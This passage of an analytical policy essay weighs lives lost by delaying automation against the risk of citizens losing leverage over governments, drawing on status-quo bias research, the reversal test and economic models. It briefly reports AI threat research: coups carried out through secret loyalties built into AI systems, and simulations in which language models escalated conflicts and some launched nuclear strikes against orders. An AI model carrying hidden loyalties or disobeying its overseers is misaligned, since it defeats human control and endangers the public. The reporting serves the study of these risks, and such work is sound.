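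The wider evidence on oil is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that becoming more dependent on oil didn't generally make a country less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one. This suggests that a democracy could survive no longer needing its citizens' taxes if its institutions were already strong.

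But the comparison may understate the danger from AI. Norway still needs Norwegian police officers, judges and civil servants, and even the Gulf monarchies need guards. The oil studies therefore test only what happens when a state no longer needs its people's money.

### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. The loss of influence they describe is fast and deliberate, unlike the slow one described by Kulveit and colleagues, which nobody has to plan.

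"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could build secret loyalties into these systems, which might stay hidden until the systems were in use throughout the army. Or a few people at a company or in a government could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. The paper's recommendations include building AI to refuse to help with coups, checking it for hidden loyalties, and giving several bodies access to the most powerful systems.

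The first route depends on automating the jobs in this section. The second only requires the government to buy the software, so a human officer who relies on it might not notice anything wrong. Keeping human soldiers helps against the second route only if they can act without the software.

However, soldiers who can disobey can also overthrow an elected government. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful, and armed forces were behind many of them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems, if successfully controlled, don't form independent power bases. In a country with frequent military coups, an automated army might be safer than a human one if it obeyed the constitution rather than the president, but nobody can yet verify that a powerful AI system would do so.

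### What human forces cost

Human officers sometimes kill people they should not have. American police shoot and kill about 1,000 people a year, according to the Washington Post's count. Many of those killed were armed and dangerous, but some were not. An officer may shoot because she fears for her life, whereas a robot could wait or approach unarmed. If robots prevented a tenth of these deaths, they would save about 100 lives a year, as well as some officers' lives. The tenth is a guess, because nobody has tested this. A faulty robot could also make the same mistake in every city that bought it.

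Some of this benefit doesn't require giving up human authority. In Dallas in 2016, after a gunman shot five officers dead, police killed him by sending a robot with explosives towards him. The robot kept officers out of danger, but they chose the target and set off the explosives themselves.

Slow justice also does harm. Defendants jailed in New York were held for about two months on average, and detention makes people more likely to be convicted and less likely to have a job later. In England and Wales, nearly 80,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court in late 2025. Automating bail decisions would hardly shorten these waits, since a bail hearing often takes only minutes. Automating trials would save much more time, but trials are where it matters most to have a judge or jury who can refuse to convict.

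About 7,000 American service members died in the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, some of them on patrols and convoys that machines could have taken over. But a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may find it easier to start a war, which would offset some of the gain from using machines and put more foreign civilians in danger.

A state that refuses to automate could also lose a war. In Ukraine, electronic jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that software steering the drone by itself on the final approach raises the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. To hit 100 targets, an army without this software would need about 500 to 1,000 drones instead of 125 to 145, and several times as many pilots. Its country might lose territory or its independence,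 and people conquered by a government they can't vote out would lose their influence too.

Countries could avoid this disadvantage by agreeing to abstain together, but Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why this is difficult. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. Nobody has a comparable test for what an AI system will do. Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. This may therefore be the wrong time for a treaty, and Fujimoto and Benz discuss ways to build trust by making military AI more transparent.

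Competition doesn't favour automating every decision, though. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which five language models played national leaders and all of them tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In another set of simulations, some of the 12 newer models tested launched nuclear strikes against orders. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and simulations may not predict how models would act in a real war, but a state that let AI decide whether to attack might lose more than it gained from speed.

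Soldiers' ability to refuse orders matters most when a government turns on its own people. The case for automation is strongest against foreign armies, so a state could automate drone guidance and air defence while leaving policing and the control of protests to humans. But a government can also use its army at home, as the Soviet plotters did when they sent tanks into Moscow. If those tanks had needed no crews, the plotters would not have needed the Alpha unit.

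## How much of the resistance is status-quo bias

Human tank crews are worth keeping because they can refuse an order. But people may also want to keep human workers because of status-quo bias, a preference for the present arrangement just because it is the present one. People with this bias can easily mistake it for caution.

### Choosing what is already there

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students questionnaires about imaginary decisions. In one question, some students read that they had inherited money and had to choose one of four investments. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and that switching would cost almost nothing. Students chose municipal bonds 32% of the time when no investment was in place, 47% when the money was already in the bonds, and 21% when it was in another investment.

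Across all the questions, the answers roughly fitted two equations:

$$S = 0.177 + 0.83N \qquad A = 0.83N$$

Here $N$ is the share of people who pick an option when nothing is in place, $S$ is the share when that option is the existing arrangement, and $A$ is the share when something else is. If there are two options, an option that 39% of people would otherwise choose gets half the votes when it is already in place.

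In another question, students divided scarce water between a town and its farmers. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if he had given it 300,000. A difference of 200,000 in the old allocation therefore changed the new one by about 50,000, so the students leaned towards the existing arrangement but didn't copy it.

The students' choices were hypothetical, with no money at stake. But Xiao, Lam and colleagues, in *Revisiting status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans and found strong support for the bias in three of the four. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, also cite a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable power than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability.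 About 60% of the customers with reliable power preferred what they had, and under 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with unreliable power, 58% preferred what they had and under 6% wanted the reliable service. Some of these customers may have bought generators or got used to power cuts, but it is unlikely that both groups happened to have the service that suited them.

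If legislators behaved like the students in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, a state that already bars driverless cars could keep its ban with 39% support. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser warn against applying their equations to real elections, and legislators also answer to unions and companies, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how much the bias could matter.

### Harm by acting and harm by doing nothing

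Keeping the present arrangement usually means doing nothing, and people tend to judge harm they cause by acting more severely than harm they allow. Psychologists call this omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but kills some children through side effects. They asked how many vaccine deaths per 10,000 children the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would answer 9. Of the students, 9% said 9 or 10, while 23% would tolerate none.

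Some students objected to forcing parents to vaccinate, so dislike of compulsion may explain part of the result. But in a second experiment, students set about the same limit for vaccinating their own child as for a law requiring vaccination, between 5 and 6 deaths in 10,000. They became more reluctant when they read that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine and that no test could identify them, even though this didn't change the overall risk.

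The students were much more willing to vaccinate if the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, and 47% then accepted the maximum risk. Robotaxis don't meet this condition, because most of the people they hit would not have been hit by human drivers. An official who allows robotaxis may therefore feel responsible for the injuries they cause, but not for the larger number that human drivers would have caused.

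It's unclear how common omission bias is. Ritov and Baron say that most of their subjects showed none, which is hard to reconcile with the first experiment. They also note that people in positions of responsibility, a group that would include many regulators, sometimes lean towards acting. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute that the vaccine studies demonstrate the bias at all.

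Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, varied the status quo separately from whether people acted. Their subjects always judged acts that led to the worse outcome to be worse than omissions that did. This may help explain why opponents kept driverless cars out of Massachusetts and New York, where legislators only had to do nothing, but failed to do so in Minneapolis. However, the mayor's veto explains the Minneapolis result well enough without psychology.

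### How safe a driverless car has to be

In a study that Insurance Journal (2018) described, Peng Liu and two colleagues surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Half answered questions about the risks they would accept from human-driven cars, and the other half about self-driving cars. The researchers concluded that the public would want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Later studies in China and South Korea produced the same range, and suggested that people accepted less risk from self-driving cars because they trusted them less.

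Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested two explanations for why people demand that self-driving cars be much safer than human drivers. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it does as well as a person or better. The other is that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

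In their first survey, 1,745 Americans said how much safer than average a driver would have to be before they would ride with it. Half answered about a self-driving taxi and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Participants also rated their own driving, and the median respondent thought 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them. People who rated themselves highly wanted the car to be safer. Some of that link may come from the question format, since people who push one slider to the right may do the same with the next.

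In a third study of 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues tried to change half the participants' opinion of their own driving by telling them that most people overrate themselves. That half then placed themselves at the 61st percentile of drivers on average, compared with the 73rd for the other half, and they became less demanding about human drivers. But their demands on self-driving cars didn't change significantly. Across the study, people wanted a self-driving car to be better than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be better than 68%.

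So distrust of machines seems to matter more than vanity. Vanity should matter little for robotaxis, because someone who would otherwise call an Uber wouldn't be driving either way. A voter who drives to work might still mistakenly compare robotaxis with her own driving. Researchers may encourage this mistake. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that they usually ask how risky people find self-driving cars, and seldom how risky they find the human drivers around them.

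Support also depends on how safe people are asked to assume the cars are. In a British survey reported in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 37% of people said they would use a self-driving car as safe as a competent and careful driver, 57% would use one slightly safer, and about three in four would use one much safer. In another survey in February 2025, support for introducing the cars widely almost doubled if they would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than leave them unchanged. This suggests people respond to safety evidence more than the American results imply.

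Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, more than even Liu's respondents wanted. Voters who accept these figures and still want Waymo kept out must therefore have another reason or be relying on a feeling that the figures don't change. Demanding a wide safety margin is partly sensible, because a software fault can affect a whole fleet, while a human driver's faults affect only one car.

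Many people have a reason other than status-quo bias to resist automation. In a national American survey that UC San Diego announced, over 60% said they would probably or definitely avoid riding in a driverless car, and about 85% expected driverless cars to cost jobs in ride-hailing and delivery. A driver who opposes robotaxis because she would lose her income isn't biased, since she is right about the loss. Her passengers and neighbours, who would lose much less, are more likely to be influenced by habit.

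The monitor that Minneapolis wanted may appeal to that habit. *Top-down norms and psychological empowerment* cites research in which people considered driverless cars safer and more acceptable with a human supervisor inside. As the earlier calculations showed, a monitor would probably make passengers feel safer without making them much safer.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect status-quo bias when nobody can calculate all the consequences of a change. Their example is a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people think the result would be bad overall, perhaps because society would become more competitive or more unequal. Bostrom and Ord then ask whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. Most opponents of the treatment would say no to that too.

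If both changes would be bad, the present level must be better than the levels just above and below it. With $V(p)$ as the overall value of having the quantity at level $p$, and $p_0$ as the present level, the opponent believes that

$$V(p_0 - \varepsilon) < V(p_0) > V(p_0 + \varepsilon)$$

for some small change $\varepsilon$. Most points on a curve are not peaks, so it would be a coincidence if the present level happened to be one. The opponent should therefore explain why it is. If she can't, she probably prefers the present level because it is the present level.

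The double reversal test adds a scenario in which poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and a permanent treatment can raise intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the poison disappears, and people will become more intelligent than they originally were unless someone puts poison back in the water. Hardly anyone would do that. Leaving the water clean has the same result as giving people the treatment when there was no poison, so giving the treatment then should be good too. This version accounts for the costs of change and the risks, because people consider both when they decide whether to add the poison.

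The table applies the simple test to the cases in this report. Someone who opposes automation in any of these cases because it would reduce the human role should consider whether a larger human role than today's would be better.

| Case | Change that opponents resist | Opposite change |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Fewer jobs driving people | Put drivers on automatic airport trains |
| Breast screening | One radiologist for most mammograms instead of two | Three radiologists for every mammogram |
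| AI therapy | More support from software | Ban general chatbots from giving emotional support |
| Prescription renewals | Renewals without a doctor | A doctor's full reassessment before every refill |
| Port cranes | One operator for several yard cranes | Two operators for every crane |
| Bail | Judges who have to follow a score | Judges who never see a score |
| Armed force | Machines in place of soldiers | Conscription, so that more citizens serve |

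People who resist automation but would accept the opposite change, adding more human involvement, aren't showing status-quo bias, though they may be wrong for other reasons. I expect few people would want drivers put on airport trains or a second operator on every crane, but some want to restrict general chatbots, at least for children. Utah's medical licensing board could, without contradicting itself, ask busy clinics to reassess patients before every refill. Supporters of conscription sometimes argue that an army of ordinary citizens is harder to turn against the public.

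In the breast-screening row, an opponent may care more about how many cancers screening finds than about how many readers there are. Somebody who worries that AI will find too many harmless cancers could consistently favour less screening than women have now, and some critics of mammography do. The double test is more useful for opponents who simply want to keep two readers. Many of England's breast radiologists are due to retire soon. If AI made up for the lost readers and kept the number of cancers found steady, most people would welcome it. If enough new radiologists then arrived to raise that number, it would be strange to switch off the AI to bring it back down. So the AI would probably be worth having even without the shortage, provided the extra cancers aren't mostly harmless.

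The tests work best for small changes in a quantity that can go up or down. They cover only consequences, so they can't settle whether a defendant has a right to a human judge. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought.

Dockworkers' desire to keep their leverage is hard to dismiss as status-quo bias. The guards at Los Angeles and Long Beach showed that a small group can threaten a whole port. Adding a thousand dockworkers wouldn't increase that power much, and losing a thousand might not reduce it much. But if automation left only a handful of technicians, the power could disappear. A dockworker can therefore oppose full automation without claiming that the present number of jobs is ideal. This argument justifies keeping only enough workers to stop the port, though, which is far fewer than the union wants to protect.

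The same pattern makes the reversal test less useful when many small changes add up. Each new robotaxi or automated office might pass the test by itself, while all of them together remove the leverage people have over governments. Kulveit and colleagues worry most about this cumulative loss, where the test gives the least guidance.

### Would a safer city bring the drivers back?

Imagine a city where robotaxis replaced taxi drivers years ago and passengers now suffer 80% fewer injuries. The former drivers have found other work or retired. If a council member proposed banning the robotaxis so that drivers could regain their bargaining power, the proposal would surely fail. For a fleet of the size considered earlier, the ban would lead to about 60 more injury crashes a year.

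If nobody would accept that tradeoff to restore the drivers' power, it is hard to see why a city should accept it to preserve that power. Part of the answer is that thousands of drivers in today's Minneapolis would lose an income they rely on. In the imagined city, drivers have already lost theirs, and a ban wouldn't give them back the years they spent without it. Restoring the jobs also might not restore the power, since the new drivers would depend on the council to keep the ban, just as the monitors would have.

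The imagined voters may be biased too, since they grew up with robotaxis and, like the electricity customers, probably prefer what they have. People who had slowly lost their influence over the government might also forget why it mattered. Their contentment would do little to show that the loss was harmless, so the thought experiment is weak evidence on its own.

Suppose a country had automated its army and its president alone controlled it. Even if this saved soldiers' lives, many citizens would want human officers back, because they would remember or imagine what the president could do. Many would also want human judges who could refuse to jail his opponents, even if those judges made more mistakes than machines about who would miss a court date. I doubt many would want human drivers back in automated taxis or human operators back in automated yard cranes. This difference suggests that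 status-quo bias explains more of the public's resistance to robotaxis than of its resistance to robot soldiers.

### Replies that can pass the test

Bostrom and Ord accept that there are sometimes good reasons to keep the present arrangement, such as the cost of changing it. The metric system is better than American units, but the United States might still be right not to switch. This reason applies to drivers and dockworkers, who may have trained for the job or borrowed money for a car, but hardly to radiologists, who are too scarce to lose their jobs. Because the cost of changing comes once and the benefit continues every year, that cost is a reason to compensate people or introduce the machines slowly, but a poor reason to keep the machines out for good.

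Irreversibility is a better reason for caution. In an invented example, a change has a 90% chance of a gain worth 5 and a 10% chance of a loss worth 100. Its expected value is

$$0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 100 = -5.5.$$

If people could notice the loss early and undo the change after suffering a tenth of it, the expected value would be $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 10 = 3.5$, and the change would be worth trying. A city can undo its decision on robotaxis fairly easily, because most adults can drive. A health service would need years to train new radiologists if its current ones retired or lost their skills. A country that gave its president an obedient robot army might never be able to undo that choice. So this reply is strongest for armed force, fairly strong for radiologists' skills, and weak for taxis as long as other cities still have drivers.

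Uncertainty alone is a weaker argument against change than people often think. Bostrom and Ord point out that an unpredictable change may turn out better than expected as well as worse, so uncertainty favours the present arrangement only when the expected losses outweigh the expected gains. Waiting makes sense when it will produce information that could change the decision. England's EDITH trial of AI in breast screening should do that, and trials of therapy chatbots could too. Ritov and Baron's students were wrong to become more reluctant because they lacked information that nobody could obtain. A regulator who refuses to approve Waymo's cars until their safety is certain is closer to making the students' mistake than to waiting for useful trial results.

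The most interesting reply to the charge of status-quo bias is that human workers do useful things that nobody planned. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument about evolution, which may have given the human heart about the right size without anyone designing it. They answer that the argument works only if the conditions that shaped a trait still hold and if what evolution favoured is also good for people. No equally reliable process shapes jobs, but some seem to have gained a protective function by accident. Officers in the Soviet Alpha unit refused to storm parliament, and dockworkers in Durban turned away weapons, though neither group was hired for that purpose.

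This reply fits soldiers, judges and, to a lesser extent, dockworkers, because their refusals are known to have mattered at times. Radiologists and therapists may do something similar when they object to an employer's cost-cutting. The reply fits taxi drivers badly, because the powers nobody planned to give them include refusing a passenger with a wheelchair. Unnoticed work can also be harmful, so anyone who appeals to it should say what the work is and who benefits.

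### Favouring the new and the measurable

Opponents of change can accuse its supporters of being biased in its favor, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. Shariff and colleagues' second survey provides some evidence of this bias. Of the 449 people who answered about self-driving cars, 19 (about 4%) would ride in one even if it ranked among the worst 1% of drivers, compared with one of the 447 who answered about human drivers. Such enthusiasts are too few to decide an election, but they probably work at and invest in robotaxi companies more often than other people do. Companies can also be too keen on new machines, as some port operators seem to have been.

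A bias towards what people can measure may matter more. Researchers can estimate how many crashes a robotaxi avoids, to within a few percentage points for injuries, but nobody has a unit for the influence that drivers lose. An official who compares the two will probably write down the crashes and add a sentence about "social effects", which in practice counts the influence as zero. The bail studies have the same weakness, since they count missed court dates but not a judge's ability to resist a government.

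Technical staff may give too much weight to statistics, while council members may distort the same vote in the other direction by giving too much weight to the people in the room. Council members can see the drivers who would lose work but not the passengers who would avoid a crash. It would be a mistake to correct only one of these biases.

An effect that hasn't been measured isn't necessarily large. If nobody can measure how much a job protects democracy, nobody can disprove the claim that it does. Researchers could partly check such claims against history by counting how often soldiers, judges or dockworkers have refused to do something harmful, how often the refusal worked, and how often they used the same power only for themselves. For soldiers, the refusal in Moscow supports the claim, while the massacre at Józefów and many military coups count against it. Rideshare drivers in Minnesota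 have won higher pay, but their campaign includes no example of drivers using their power to protect anyone else.

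## Weighing lives lost now against the risk of losing human control

Counting past refusals could show whether keeping humans in a job has ever protected anyone, but not how many deaths that protection is worth. A simple calculation gives a first estimate.

### The break-even sum

Suppose that a delay costs $D$ lives and lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by $\Delta p$. If $N$ people are alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

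$$\Delta p > \frac{D}{N}.$$

About 8.2 billion people are alive now. If a delay leads to 10,000 deaths, it can be expected to save at least as many lives if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by at least 10,000 / 8.2 billion, or about 1.2 in a million.

But the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear need not kill anyone. To allow for this, let $w$ be the share of the value of a person's remaining life that the loss of influence would take away. The condition becomes

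$$\Delta p > \frac{D}{wN}.$$

If powerlessness takes away half the value of a life, offsetting the 10,000 deaths requires cutting the risk of losing control by 2.4 in a million. If it takes away a tenth, the required cut is 12 in a million, and if a hundredth, about 120. People will disagree about this fraction, $w$, since a government that no longer needs its citizens might imprison them or keep them in comfort. If it also cured their diseases, $w$ could be negative for someone who cares only about health and income. A permanent loss of control would also affect people not yet born. At roughly 130 million births a year, counting the next century's children would lower the figure of 1.2 in a million to about 0.5.

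The table applies the formula to estimates from the earlier cases, using the high end where there is a range.

| Delay | Lives lost | Reduction needed if everyone would die | Reduction needed if $w$ is a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis kept out of one mid-sized city for a year | 0.2 | 1 in 40 billion | 1 in 4 billion |
| No AI prescription renewals in Utah for a year | 40 | 1 in 205 million | 1 in 20 million |
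| AI breast screening in England three years later | 350 | 1 in 23 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| The 10,000-life example | 10,000 | 1 in 820,000 | 1 in 82,000 |
| Driverless cars 20 years later across the US, in RAND's illustration | 520,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1,600 |

On these figures, a city could justify a year without robotaxis by claiming that it reduced the chance of a permanent loss of human control by one part in four billion. Nobody could support or refute that claim.

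### Why the sum settles little

The formula requires the effect of a particular rule, which can be zero even if the overall danger is large. Someone who puts the chance of disempowerment at 10% can consistently believe that a monitor in a Minneapolis taxi doesn't change it, since keeping a city's taxi drivers doesn't stop a national government from automating its army. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that each step toward a catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that blocking one route may not lower the overall risk if others stay open.

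Resisting automation can also backfire. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* describes how high wages give companies a reason to automate. So a dockworkers' union that wins a large raise by blocking cranes increases the reward for building a port that doesn't need the union. Bostrom warns that if a pause in AI development comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it matters. Similarly, a robotaxi ban that voters come to resent could make it harder to pass a ban on robot police.

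Suppose a rule would change the risk by 10 in a million, but nobody is sure in which direction. If $q$ is the probability that it lowers the risk, the average reduction is $(2q - 1) \times 10$ in a million. For that to exceed 1.2 in a million, $q$ must be above 56%. A defender of the rule therefore needs a reason to think it is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't provide one.

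The same reasoning would also justify almost any restriction. Imagine that automating all the world's work would raise the chance of permanent disempowerment by 10 percentage points, and that each of about 3.6 billion workers contributes equally to preventing this. With $w$ at a tenth, each job would then be worth

$$\frac{0.1}{3.6 \text{ billion}} \times 0.1 \times 8.2 \text{ billion} \approx 0.023$$

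lives. A company that replaced 44 clerks with software would have done as much harm as killing someone, and most office software of the past 50 years should have been illegal. Supporters of automation can use the sum too. They could say that pointless restrictions discredit the important ones, and so raise the risk by a few parts in a million.

Engineers estimate the very small probabilities of nuclear reactor accidents from the failure rates of pumps and valves they have tested. No such failure rates exist for the parts of a democracy. Without them, showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1.2 in a million would take 2.5 million comparable cases with no failures. History provides perhaps a few dozen cases of governments that stopped needing their people in some respect, and even those are hard to interpret, as the oil-funded states show. An estimate of "one in a million" for a staffing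 rule could easily be a hundred times too high or too low.

The calculation is more useful for comparing restrictions than for justifying one. If keeping humans in command of police forces and keeping humans at the wheel of taxis led to the same number of deaths, the first would be a much better choice because it does more to protect human control, whatever the absolute probabilities of losing it. A society willing to accept 10,000 deaths to keep its government answerable should look for the restrictions that provide the most protection for that number of deaths.

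### Many small contributions

Jobs probably don't all contribute equally to the protection, because workers' leverage may hold up until few of them are left and then collapse. At the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, 250 guards were enough to threaten a shutdown. If leverage disappears below a fixed number of workers, cutting a job reduces the protection only when it takes the workforce below that number.

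Nobody knows where such a threshold lies for a whole society, so what matters is the chance that a particular loss of jobs crosses it. If a society has $n$ jobs that matter and automates $m$ of them, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere, that chance is $m/n$. This gives the same answer as giving each job an equal share. In the invented example above, the jobs of Minneapolis's 10,000 rideshare drivers would be worth about 230 lives, far more than robotaxis would save there in a year.

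But if the threshold lies in the last fifth of the jobs, keeping people in the first four-fifths does nothing to protect human control, and each remaining job protects it five times as much as the average. A society could also choose to automate taxi drivers first and keep its soldiers, who are much harder for a government to do without. The low threshold at the ports is some evidence for this picture, though a single port can't show how a whole country would behave.

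The danger is that each group's work looks irrelevant to keeping human control when its turn comes, until a country automates work that matters. Similarly, no single boat's catch endangered the cod off Newfoundland, yet the stock collapsed and Canada closed the fishery in 1992. Regulators usually deal with this problem by limiting the total catch to well below the level that would endanger the stock and dividing that limit among the boats. By analogy, a country would do better to decide how much human involvement it needs across its army, courts and government than to ask whether each job is indispensable.

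A single decision can be judged at the margin, by what it alone changes, or as a precedent, by what would happen if everyone in a similar position decided the same way. At the margin, the Minneapolis drivers hardly matter. Precedent is the better guide when decisions are linked, as when other cities copy Minneapolis or when the same reasoning would persuade all of them.

However, precedent multiplies the harm as well as the benefit. If 100 cities like the one in the table kept robotaxis out, their roads would have about 20 more deaths and 400 more serious crashes a year. Let $B(k)$ be the protection that $k$ cities provide together. Looking at all the cities instead of one strengthens the case for keeping robotaxis out only if $B(k)/k$, the average protection per city, rises with $k$. It can rise if protection requires a minimum number of drivers, since a million drivers could paralyse a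 country while one city's drivers might protect nothing.

The precedent also depends on why Minneapolis gave up its taxi drivers. If it did so because robotaxis crash less, that would support replacing soldiers with more accurate robots. But if the reason was that taxi drivers have no power to refuse anything that matters, the precedent would support keeping soldiers, who do have that power.

### Three economic models

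*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to perform every task that people can. In the model, work consists of small tasks of differing complexity, and machines take over the simpler ones first. Automation displaces workers, but it also leads to investment in more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse.

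Korinek and Suh then let the government keep some tasks human on purpose. They call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. The pace of automation that makes wages grow fastest is

$$a = (1 - \sigma) \times G,$$

where $a$ is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, $G$ is the growth rate that the economy can sustain by accumulating machines, and $\sigma$ is how easily one task can replace another (below 1 if most tasks are hard to do without). With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and $G$ at 4%, the government should let machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks every year. Wages therefore grow more slowly if automation is too slow, as well as if it's too fast.

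In their simulation, full automation would otherwise arrive within 20 years. A government that wants the highest wages lets automation proceed at its natural speed for about 14 years and then slows it down. Wages then keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost 100% of what the economy could have produced. People can still get much richer, because the loss is measured against that potential. If unrestricted output grew by 20% a year and restricted output by 4%, then after 30 years the country would be producing nearly 99% less than it could have, but people would still be three times as rich as when they started.

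Workers gain only if output needs the reserved tasks. A judge's work might meet this condition, since contracts and property depend on courts, but a taxi monitor's doesn't, because the car drives without her. If tasks have no maximum complexity and enough hard ones remain, wages can keep rising without any limit on automation. The government also has to keep its restriction in place while the sacrifice grows every year. Korinek and Suh themselves expect that leaving judgments to people could become untenable once machines are demonstrably fairer. Nottingham objects to their solution because society would give up growth to benefit people who already have jobs. Nottingham would rather use AI to make people more capable.

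Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares growth with the risk that AI kills everyone. In his simpler model, it's worth using the AI for another year as long as

$$\delta \times v < g,$$

where $g$ is the extra growth in consumption that year, $\delta$ is the chance that the AI kills everyone that year, and $v$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000, so $v$ is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth with a 1% annual risk, the left side is 6% and people should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, it's 12% and they should not start.

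As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and $v$ rises, so they eventually stop taking the risk. When they stop depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If it falls slowly, as in the logarithmic form economists often use, they should run the 1% risk for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If it falls faster, with a "risk aversion" of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

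Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk worth taking, with and without medical progress that halves the death rate.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At higher levels of risk aversion, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can improve a life only so much. Longer life justifies a much larger risk, since it's the same kind of good as the lives at stake. This suggests that cheaper shoes from an automated port are a weak reason to accept any risk to human control, while fewer crashes or cancer deaths are a stronger one.

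These limits apply to the risk of extinction. If disempowerment removed only a quarter of the value of life and people kept the new wealth, the 4.9% limit would rise to about 20%. Jones also notes that his model treats the certain death of 10% of people as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies, and that many people consider the second worse. The break-even calculation makes the same assumption. Someone who considers the second worse would accept more deaths from a delay to avoid extinction, but might not do so to avoid a loss of influence.

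Jones's model has no option to wait while research makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) added one in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* and, after correcting an error in his code, found that some pause was best in certain settings.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but each quiet year makes one less likely. If a disaster happens, some industries can't go back to the old technology. An industry should switch when

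$$\text{yearly gain} > \mu \times \lambda \times \eta \times L.$$

Here $\mu$ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, $\lambda$ is how quickly it would arrive if so, $\eta$ is the chance that the industry would get stuck, and $L$ is the total loss from being stuck.

In an invented example, an industry would gain 20 a year from switching and lose about 6,300 if it got stuck. With $\mu$ at 20% and $\lambda$ at 10% a year, it should switch only if its chance of getting stuck is below about 16%. After ten years without a disaster, $\mu$ would have fallen to about 8%, and the industry could accept a higher chance. The best path is therefore to start with industries where a disaster would do little damage and speed up later. Companies left alone adopt too quickly, because some of the harm falls on others. If the government can't tax each industry separately, it can still help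 by banning the technology where it could do the most damage until the risk has fallen.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find, surprisingly, that if a technology improves very quickly, people should eventually adopt it more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage and because a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous future gains. The second reason holds for output but not for lives, so the model fits port automation better than cancer screening. A country that automates its ports five years late can catch up, but one that automates cancer screening five years late can't bring back the women who died because their cancers were missed in the meantime.

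The case for gradual adoption depends on some industries being unable to go back to the old technology. If every industry always could, $\eta$ would be zero, and each should switch as soon as the new technology was better. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not they use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, disputes this assumption. If harms appear only in real use, faster adoption reveals them sooner, and the case for adopting faster is stronger if people can reverse the decision.

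Experience with driverless taxis supports Gans's argument, because driving on public roads exposed Waymo's trouble with school buses and freeway construction zones, and California could then order the cars off its freeways. A loss of leverage is harder to discover through experience, since workers may learn of it only when they strike and the work continues without them. Fast adoption therefore makes sense for taxis, where a city can reverse its decision, but it makes much less sense for an army.

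### Deaths from delaying advanced AI

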